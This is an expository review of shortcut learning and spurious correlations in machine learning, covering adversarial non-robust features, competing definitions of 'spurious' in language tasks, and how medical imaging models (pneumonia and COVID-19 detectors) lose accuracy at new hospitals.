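The table shows the largest subset of each benchmark that met the researchers' threshold for a negative correlation, −0.3. A few extreme models can strongly affect ordinary correlation, so the last column gives rank correlation, which depends only on the models' order.

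| Benchmark | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
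| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave more extreme results. For a subset of 10,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99, so models that did better on their training sources almost always did worse on these images.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under rank correlation. Their results support this for the X-rays and the comments, but not for hospital 5 or the sketches. In those two cases the rank correlation is positive, and a few unusual models probably produced the negative figure. The method also found no large reversal in the sketches.

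#### Ruling out images that are merely hard

Salaudeen and colleagues also checked whether the selected examples were simply difficult, in which case they would be weak evidence about shortcuts. They built comparison subsets from the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these subsets was usually near zero, while random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full benchmark.

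This control is weaker than it looks. If every model fails every example in a subset, they all score zero, so there is no variation to correlate. In some larger subsets, the hardest examples also gave clearly negative correlations. For 5,000 images from hospital 5, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.43 for OODSelect. The difference was much larger for the X-rays, where 10,000 of the hardest images gave −0.37 and OODSelect gave −0.99.

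#### The chest X-rays

The models learned from four collections of X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and were tested on images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. On the selected images, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest area. One category of pleural condition appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in their proportions by sex and race and in how often support devices appeared. The share of images with no finding was nearly the same, at 39% and 38%, so it does not explain the reversal.

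If better models tended to do worse on the subset, which made up 77% of the images, their overall advantage must have come from the other 23%.

#### Does choosing examples by their failures weaken the conclusion?

If two models make different mistakes, the weaker one will get some examples right that the stronger one gets wrong. Someone who built a test set from those examples could always reverse the models' ranking. A search through tens of thousands of images will find many such examples by chance.

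The results on held-out models remove most of this worry. If the mistakes were accidents of particular models, the reversal should have disappeared in models that the search never used. It remained in those models, and it also remained, with a change in strength, when they came from different architecture families, so the good models share these mistakes.

The shared mistakes could still come from something other than a shortcut, because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. If the training collections count a faint scar as a finding and the new one does not, the models that best learned the training guidelines would score worst on such images, even if they read every X-ray as a careful radiologist would. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, without training them on either source. These models' accuracy on the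 selected examples rose with their accuracy on the original source. This is some evidence against plain labelling errors, which should lower the scores of better models wherever they were trained, but a difference in guidelines could still explain the mistakes.

A correlation also gives the direction of a relationship but not its slope. A correlation of −0.99 could describe models whose accuracy falls by thirty points or by half a point. And a subset of 55,000 images with a mildly negative correlation may consist of a smaller group that better models get wrong, combined with images on which all the models do about equally well. The 77% is therefore an upper limit on the size of a chosen mixture, not a measure of the share of patients whom a shortcut harms. The experiment does establish that a strong positive correlation overall can conceal large groups of examples in which the correlation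 is negative.

### How an average hides a reversal

Two hypothetical models show how this happens. Suppose 80% of the new data are ordinary examples, in which the cue still works, and 20% are conflicting examples. The first model gets 85% of the ordinary examples and 60% of the conflicting ones right. The second relies more on the cue and gets 92% and 40% right, respectively.

- First model: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%
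- Second model: 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 40% = 81.6%

The second model has higher overall accuracy despite being 20 points worse on the conflicting examples, because it is seven points better on the ordinary examples, and there are four times as many of those. In a long series of such models, each relying slightly more on the cue than the last, accuracy would rise on the whole test and fall on the conflicting fifth.

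As with the two bird models, which model is more accurate overall depends on the mixture. Here the ranking reverses once conflicting examples make up more than about 26% of the data. The second model is the better choice for someone who expects the mixture to stay at 80 to 20 and cares only about the total number of errors. Someone who will use the model on a different mixture, or who cares about the patients in the smaller group, needs separate scores for the two groups.

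### Does one new-condition test predict another?

Researchers who want more than a test score on data from the same source often add a single test under new conditions. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one such test predicts success on others. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters, on either MNLI or SNLI, another dataset for the same sentence-pair task. At intervals during training, they tested each model on seven other datasets of this kind.

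Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because the model is improving. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each score under new conditions from the score on the training source, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether a model that scored higher than predicted on one test also did so on another.

They found no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Raw scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on a dataset called PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

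The finding does not contradict accuracy on the line, because the calculation is designed to remove whatever the same-source score can explain. The remainder is similar to effective robustness, and it did not carry over reliably from one test to the next. A model that does surprisingly well on HANS may have avoided one shortcut and kept several others. The study covers only one language task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen some of the test data in their original training.

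Another approach is to estimate accuracy under new conditions without labelled examples from them. One method counts how many of the new inputs a model answers with confidence above a threshold. Another measures how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, which earlier studies had mostly used to evaluate them, but the methods generally failed on natural changes such as a new camera location or a different population. A hospital therefore still has to label some of its own cases to find out how well a model will perform on its patients.

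## The view that a predictive cue is a legitimate feature

A third view holds that relying on an unintended cue need not be a fault, whereas the first two views treat it as one and disagree about how much damage it does. The designers asked for a rule with a low average error, and the cue lowers that error. The training data does not label correlations as proper or spurious, so the designers draw that distinction themselves, based on what they hoped the model would use.

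People also rely on such cues, often sensibly. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to think of ducks before woodpeckers. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for one family of models, learning a spurious correlation can improve performance on data from the training source.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The best-known evidence for this view comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a photo of a dog as a frog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change patterns that predict the answer but that people cannot see. Researchers had mostly regarded such errors as malfunctions.

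They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. It is non-robust if such changes can cancel or reverse the correlation. To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

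1. Train a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network calls it a frog. A person still sees a dog.
4. Give the altered image the label "frog" and add it to a new training set.
5. Train a fresh network on the new set alone, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

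In one version, they picked the targets at random. In the other, they shifted every class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs became "frogs" and all cats became "deer". They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine groups, such as birds and fish. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
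| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (More than half of the categories in the ImageNet subset are kinds of dog, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.)

The fixed shift gives the clearer argument. In that training set, the pictures labelled "frog" look like dogs, so a network that learned from their visible shape would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero on the ordinary test. If the alterations were only noise that confused the original network, learning to link them with "frog" would not help either, because real photographs of frogs would not contain that noise. The new network could recognise real frogs only if the alterations had added patterns that such photographs also contain.

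Both the visible shapes and the invisible patterns predicted the labels in this training set, but the network relied mostly on the invisible patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so that classifying by visible shape would be correct, the network scored only 16.2%. As a control, they repeated the experiment with alterations from a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered images to reduce reliance on non-robust features. A new network trained on the control images scored 5.8% on the ordinary test and 65.5% on the shifted one, so it had learned the visible shapes.

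The invisible patterns remained predictive under a mild change of conditions. Networks trained on the random and fixed-shift versions scored 55% and 44% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set of Recht and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". People care whether a classifier relies on an ear or on an equally predictive pattern of pixels, but neither is a more natural feature to the classifier. Avoiding the patterns that people can't see also reduced accuracy slightly. Their adversarially trained network scored 90.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, about four percentage points less than the standard one.

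### Objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) showed that the alterations can also slightly strengthen visible features. A simple linear model trained on only the robust features of the random-target set reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so part of the 63.3% may come from features that people can see. The same method trained on the fixed-shift set scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-shift result stands.

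Eric Wallace objected that the fresh network was merely copying the original one, which had learned from correct labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) largely accepts this description but denies that it weakens the experiment's conclusion. The fresh network could only have copied features, and features that were useless on ordinary images would not have helped it classify them.

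In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed alterations to fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard ones. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-shift experiment with them, accuracy on the ordinary test was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% in his own run with standard alterations. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. Their argument requires only that some useful patterns are invisible to people, and Nakkiran's result isn't evidence against that.

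### Real patterns, noise or artefacts

Buckner argues that a pattern may be an artefact, a systematic trace that an instrument leaves when it processes a signal, rather than a property of the world or random noise. For example, engineers can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, but the sum always overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot is not in the original signal, but it reliably shows where the jump is.

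Whether to use an artefact depends on the purpose. The overshoot in a heartbeat recording might help someone measure the rhythm, but it could cause serious mistakes for someone who needed the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Buckner therefore thinks it would be wasteful to discard all of a network's invisible patterns and risky to trust them before anyone knows how they arise. He recommends classifying them, finding out which network designs produce them, and checking whether different methods detect the same ones.

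Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later ran a check of that last kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used networks trained on labelled images to build separate image sets for robust and non-robust features. They then trained models on each set using four methods, three of which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy from each feature set by the accuracy from the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

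Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, which fits Buckner's suspicion of artefacts. A defender of the third view can answer that someone who only wants to classify images doesn't need features that also help fill in missing patches.

### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained on the altered images had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.2% on nine types of tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Goh's objection applies to these figures because the targets were random.

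Their other comparison avoids that problem. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on clean images and on images with artificial damage such as blur or noise.

| Images | Normal training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Normal training, damaged | Adversarial training, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

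The normally trained network was better by 10 to 12 points on clean images and worse by 21 to 33 points on damaged ones. On damaged pneumonia X-rays, however, adversarial training did not give the best result. The study used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and did not test data from other hospitals. Mouton and colleagues think the choice between the two networks should depend on where the hospital expects to use them. They add that doctors may find it hard to justify a decision based on patterns nobody can interpret, even when the patterns are accurate.

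### One sentence, several definitions

Researchers who study language have argued most explicitly about what "spurious" means. The sentence "the pizza was amazing", from *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), illustrates where they differ. If it comes from reviews by people who like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Both words predict the label in this collection, so neither is spurious by that definition. Someone who uses the definition to call "pizza" spurious must be thinking of other reviews, where the word does not predict the label.

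In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) count both words as spurious, as they would any single word. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. With two labels, exactly half of the texts containing "amazing" would be positive. They argue that meaning depends on how words combine, and that negation or sarcasm can reverse the meaning of "amazing". They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews, but they object to treating that success as evidence that a machine understands language.

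Real collections rarely meet this standard. Suppose "amazing" is balanced at first, but the people assembling the data discard a fraction r of the negative examples that contain it. The share of positive examples among those that remain is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6%. Nobody could distinguish this from chance in 100 examples, but in 10,000 it is more than five standard errors from 50%. Collecting more data in the same way therefore leaves the bias in place and makes it easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

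Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that designers can or should remove every correlation between a cue and the label. In their example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Designers could also balance pairs and longer combinations, but if they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, no text would predict its label and a model would have nothing to learn.

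They also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. A reader who knows nothing else about the review should take "amazing" as praise, even though the writer might be sarcastic. Common sense consists largely of defaults like this, which hold unless the context overrides them.

Eisenstein separates two properties that the every-word definition treats as one. A word is informative if it predicts the label, and the label is invariant to the word if changing the word does not change the label. "Pizza" is informative in this collection, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. For Eisenstein, the correlations to remove are those where, as with "pizza", the word is informative and the label is invariant to it.

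In Eisenstein's toy model, half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly opinion correlates with the dish. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, which is 80% when α is 0.6. Among people who prefer sushi, α might be −0.6 and the share 20%, so a model that had learned to use "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would be wrong about most pizza reviews. It is much harder to imagine a group of reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowledge of the task, because nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree.

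Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a word relates to a label. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if someone replaces the word. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the word is to produce the label when someone adds it to a text with a different label. "Pizza" scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. "Amazing" scores higher on both, although adding it after "not" will not make a review positive.

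In "the pizza was not amazing", the word "not" is necessary for the negative label but not sufficient, because "not bad" is praise. A model should ignore "pizza", but it needs "not" to understand the sentence. Joshi and colleagues point out that many cues that language researchers call spurious are, like "not", necessary but not sufficient. In their experiments, removing necessary cues from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

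**Counterfactual invariance.** Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the requirement on the model instead of the word. An analyst names something, Z, that should not affect the prediction. The model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. If Z is the dish, the model must give the same answer for "the pizza was amazing" and "the sushi was amazing". The formula does not say what to choose as Z. Veitch and colleagues call that a "problem-specific judgement", and someone studying which dishes people enjoy would choose differently.

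### The doctor's prior

A doctor at a hospital where pneumonia is common should suspect it more readily than a doctor elsewhere. This starting estimate, made before looking at the X-ray, is called a prior. Suppose 30% of the X-rayed patients at hospital A have pneumonia and 3% of those at hospital B. An X-ray shows a shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence:

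odds after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × 5

At hospital A, the odds rise from 0.43 to 2.14, a probability of 68%. At hospital B, they rise from 0.031 to 0.155, or 13%. If the hospitals see equal numbers of patients, a doctor who ignored the hospital would estimate about 50% at both, which is too low at A and far too high at B. A good doctor takes the hospital into account, and a model that recognises the hospital from the image and adjusts its estimate is doing the same.

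The cue causes errors when the link between hospital and disease changes. If the model is used at hospital C, where the images look like those from A but only 3% of patients have pneumonia, it will output 68% for a case where the correct probability of pneumonia is 13%. The same error occurs if prevalence at A falls to 3%. A doctor who noticed the change would revise the prior, but a trained model with fixed parameters will keep using the old one.

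Even without the hospital cue, a model trained only at A and using only the shadow would make the same mistake at C, because it would also have learned the 30% prevalence. Veitch and colleagues restrict their guarantee about new conditions to cases where the frequency of each label stays the same, because a change in frequency alters a model's expected error even if the model uses no spurious cue.

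A legitimate prior can still inflate a test score. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, a model that used only the hospital as input would have an AUC of about 0.745 on the combined data. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, because it would give every patient the same score. It would not help a doctor at A decide which patient to examine first, even if nothing about the hospitals had changed.

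### What the word "spurious" claims

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers use the word "spurious". They found that researchers use formal definitions but also judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps or harms performance on the task.

That practice makes sense if "spurious" is a claim about where a model will be used. Gardner and colleagues are concerned with every sentence a competent speaker could understand, and over that range even "amazing" is unreliable. Someone sorting restaurant reviews deals with a much narrower range, where the word is good evidence. The third view is therefore right that training data alone cannot show a cue to be spurious. But the claim can still be tested. Once someone names the places where the model will be used, data from those places can show whether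 the cue still predicts the answer.

The hospital an image came from is a legitimate feature for a model that will be used only at hospital A while the prevalence holds steady, but it is a spurious one for a model intended for sale to other hospitals, even if both models learned from the same images.

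## Medical images: what happens when a model moves to another hospital

Hospitals often use models that others developed on another hospital's images. According to Trafton's MIT article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. Medical imaging is therefore a good field for studying how often cues fail in practice and how much accuracy models lose as a result.

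### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Part of this difference came from the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels probably contributed too, because a Mount Sinai image was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

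Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on patients who were not in the training data, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
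| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, a model's score was lower by a statistically significant amount at a hospital system it had not seen than on its own source. The loss was 0.055 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai, 0.085 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH, and 0.116 for the pooled model in Indiana. The two single-hospital models showed no significant loss in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates there are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's Indiana score of 0.725 runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a loss of 0.1 or a small gain.

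A lower score can also mean that the new hospital's images are harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Comparing two models on the same images avoids this problem. On NIH images, the model trained at Mount Sinai scored only 0.033 lower than the one trained at NIH. On Mount Sinai images, the NIH model scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai model, but it had far fewer pneumonia cases to learn from, since the whole NIH collection contained 1,353, compared with 14,515 at Mount Sinai.

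### Why sorting by hospital scores 0.86

The pooled model's AUC of 0.931 is the highest in the table, but a rule that ignores the lungs reached 0.861. Zech and colleagues scored every image by its hospital's average rate of pneumonia, which ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient.

To see why, pick a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it. Let a be the share of positive cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of negative cases that do. There are three possible outcomes:

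- The rule ranks the pair correctly if the positive case comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, which has probability a(1 − b).
- It ties if both come from the same hospital, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
- It ranks the pair wrongly if the positive case comes from NIH and the negative one from Mount Sinai, which has probability (1 − a)b.

Ties count as half, so

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2

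Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, so a is about 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, so b is about 0.201. The formula gives 0.857. (The reported 0.861 is for the test images alone, which have a slightly different mix.)

Within one hospital, the rule scores only 0.5, as in the earlier example of hospitals A and B. It would also score 0.5 on the pooled data if both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia (a = b). The cue therefore comes from pooling data from hospitals with different rates.

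A network can easily detect which hospital system an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

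The pooled model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, close to the single-hospital models' 0.802 and 0.750. Training on both sources barely improved the model's ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. The rise to 0.931 came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

There is no clear sign that the model became worse at reading X-rays when it moved to Indiana, even though its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The 0.931 did not measure how well it could rank patients within a single hospital. The 0.815 is higher than the pooled model scored within either of its own hospitals, and higher than either single-hospital model scored in Indiana, although with 39 cases these differences could be due to chance.

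### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in prevalence was enough to inflate the score. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied how they divided the cases between the two hospitals. The second column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each dataset, and the last two give the measured AUCs.

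| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (formula) | Model on both hospitals | Model in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the model scored about the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. With unequal rates, its score at the training hospitals rose by as much as 0.16, well beyond what chance would explain, while its score in Indiana fell by as much as 0.09. The evidence for the fall is weaker because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, but all four unequal datasets show it. If the fall is real, the hospital cue inflated the score at the training hospitals and also kept the network from learning some of what it would otherwise have learned about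 lungs.

Training on a single hospital removes this cue but leaves subtler ones. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient images from emergency department images without error in 6,254 cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. But these rates are fairly close and few of the images came from the emergency department, so by the formula, a network that recognised the department perfectly and used no other cue would reach an AUC of only about 0.51, almost no better than chance.

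### COVID-19 detectors

Few X-rays of COVID-19 existed in 2020, so many of the research teams that published detectors for the disease that year took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly in their data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors in the same way on two datasets. One combined NIH X-rays with COVID-19 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. In the other, the COVID-19 images and the other X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. They tested each model on the dataset it was not trained on.

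In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They cropped the images to the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows near the edges. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from a national collection covering 25 British hospital centres. The table gives the AUCs from all three studies.

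| Study | Source of training images | Same-source test | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | COVID-19 from papers and websites, others from NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Separate collections from Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Separate collections from Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |
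| Harkness and colleagues | 25 British centres, ten models | 0.63 to 0.75 | Leeds: 0.65 to 0.78; Granada: 0.59 to 0.71 |

The detectors with nearly perfect scores on their own data lost the most performance at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues' two models lost about half and about 60% of their advantage over guessing. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on German and NIH images that did worse than guessing at new hospitals, so its cues tended to indicate the wrong disease there. They argue that its perfect score on familiar sources was suspicious, because the lungs alone are unlikely to show enough to distinguish the two diseases every time.

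DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the image edges and the area around the shoulders. To check the side markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, a much larger change than swapping random patches of the same size usually produced. For the positive image, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. These results come from one pair of images, and in another test, swapping markers that the maps had not highlighted had no special effect.

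The loss in performance remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They ran this check because the Spanish images might have been harder to classify even for a model that used no shortcuts. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal, whereas images in scientific papers probably show visible disease.

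These failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department, that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the published models had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Models that held up

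Harkness and colleagues' models got much lower scores on the source they were trained on, but nine of the ten did at least as well on images from Leeds, which the researchers had kept out of training. The average AUC was 0.707 on the original source and 0.714 in Leeds.

Precision, the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, fell in Leeds, from 53% to 34% for the best model. This drop is not evidence of a shortcut, because COVID-19 was only about half as common in the Leeds images, at 16% compared with 33%. If the model had caught the same share of true cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other images as before, its precision would have fallen to about 30%.

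In Granada, the average AUC fell to 0.647. Some of the drop may come from differences in the data. In the British data, an image was labelled positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the positive test had to be within 24 hours. The Spanish team had also selected and cropped the images by hand. Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in labels limits the comparison.

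The detectors that scored 0.99 on their own data scored between 0.70 and 0.76 elsewhere, close to what the better British models scored from the start. The studies used different patients and labels, but the similarity suggests that much of the gap between 0.75 and 0.99 did not reflect an ability to detect COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

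These results show that the loss in performance depends heavily on how the designers put the training data together. They don't give a failure rate for medical models in general, because the COVID-19 researchers studied a way of assembling data that they already suspected was flawed, and Harkness and colleagues chose a collection meant to avoid those flaws.

### One cue at a time

The COVID-19 collections differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) varied one cue at a time, using MRI scans of more than 900 patients with breast cancer from a single institution. The networks classified slices of the scans by whether they contained a tumour.

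For each cue, they arranged the training and validation data so that the cue matched the label perfectly. In one version, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The final test used randomly chosen patients, so the cue was no longer tied to the label. The table gives accuracy for two kinds of network, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

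| Cue linked to the label | Validation, cue intact | Test, cue broken |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% and 76% | 77% and 81% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Image flipped upside down | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Planned type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |

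Field strength reduced test accuracy by about 25 points, although Won and colleagues say that people cannot see the difference between images from the two scanners. Repeating the field-strength and flipping experiments ten times with different patients gave similar results. The other cues reduced accuracy much less, even though they also had an agreement rate of 100% in training, probably because they were harder for the networks to detect than the tumours. Some of the smaller losses may also come from having less data, because the datasets with a planted cue often contained far fewer images than those without one.

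### Cues that survive the move

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray beam's direction through the body in both of their datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still do well on the new images. Even the score of 0.76 at new hospitals may therefore be partly due to shortcuts.

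Chest drains, the tubes in the earlier example of collapsed lungs, are another cue that can still be predictive at a new hospital. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that showed how drains affect the detection of collapsed lungs. The AUC formula applies to any cue that is either present or absent. Suppose a drain appears in 80% of images with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others. A model that detected only drains would have an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.05)/2, or 0.875, at every hospital with these rates. Among patients without a drain, who include everyone still waiting for treatment, its AUC would be 0.5. Zech and colleagues warn that models of this kind may transfer well and still be of little use to doctors.

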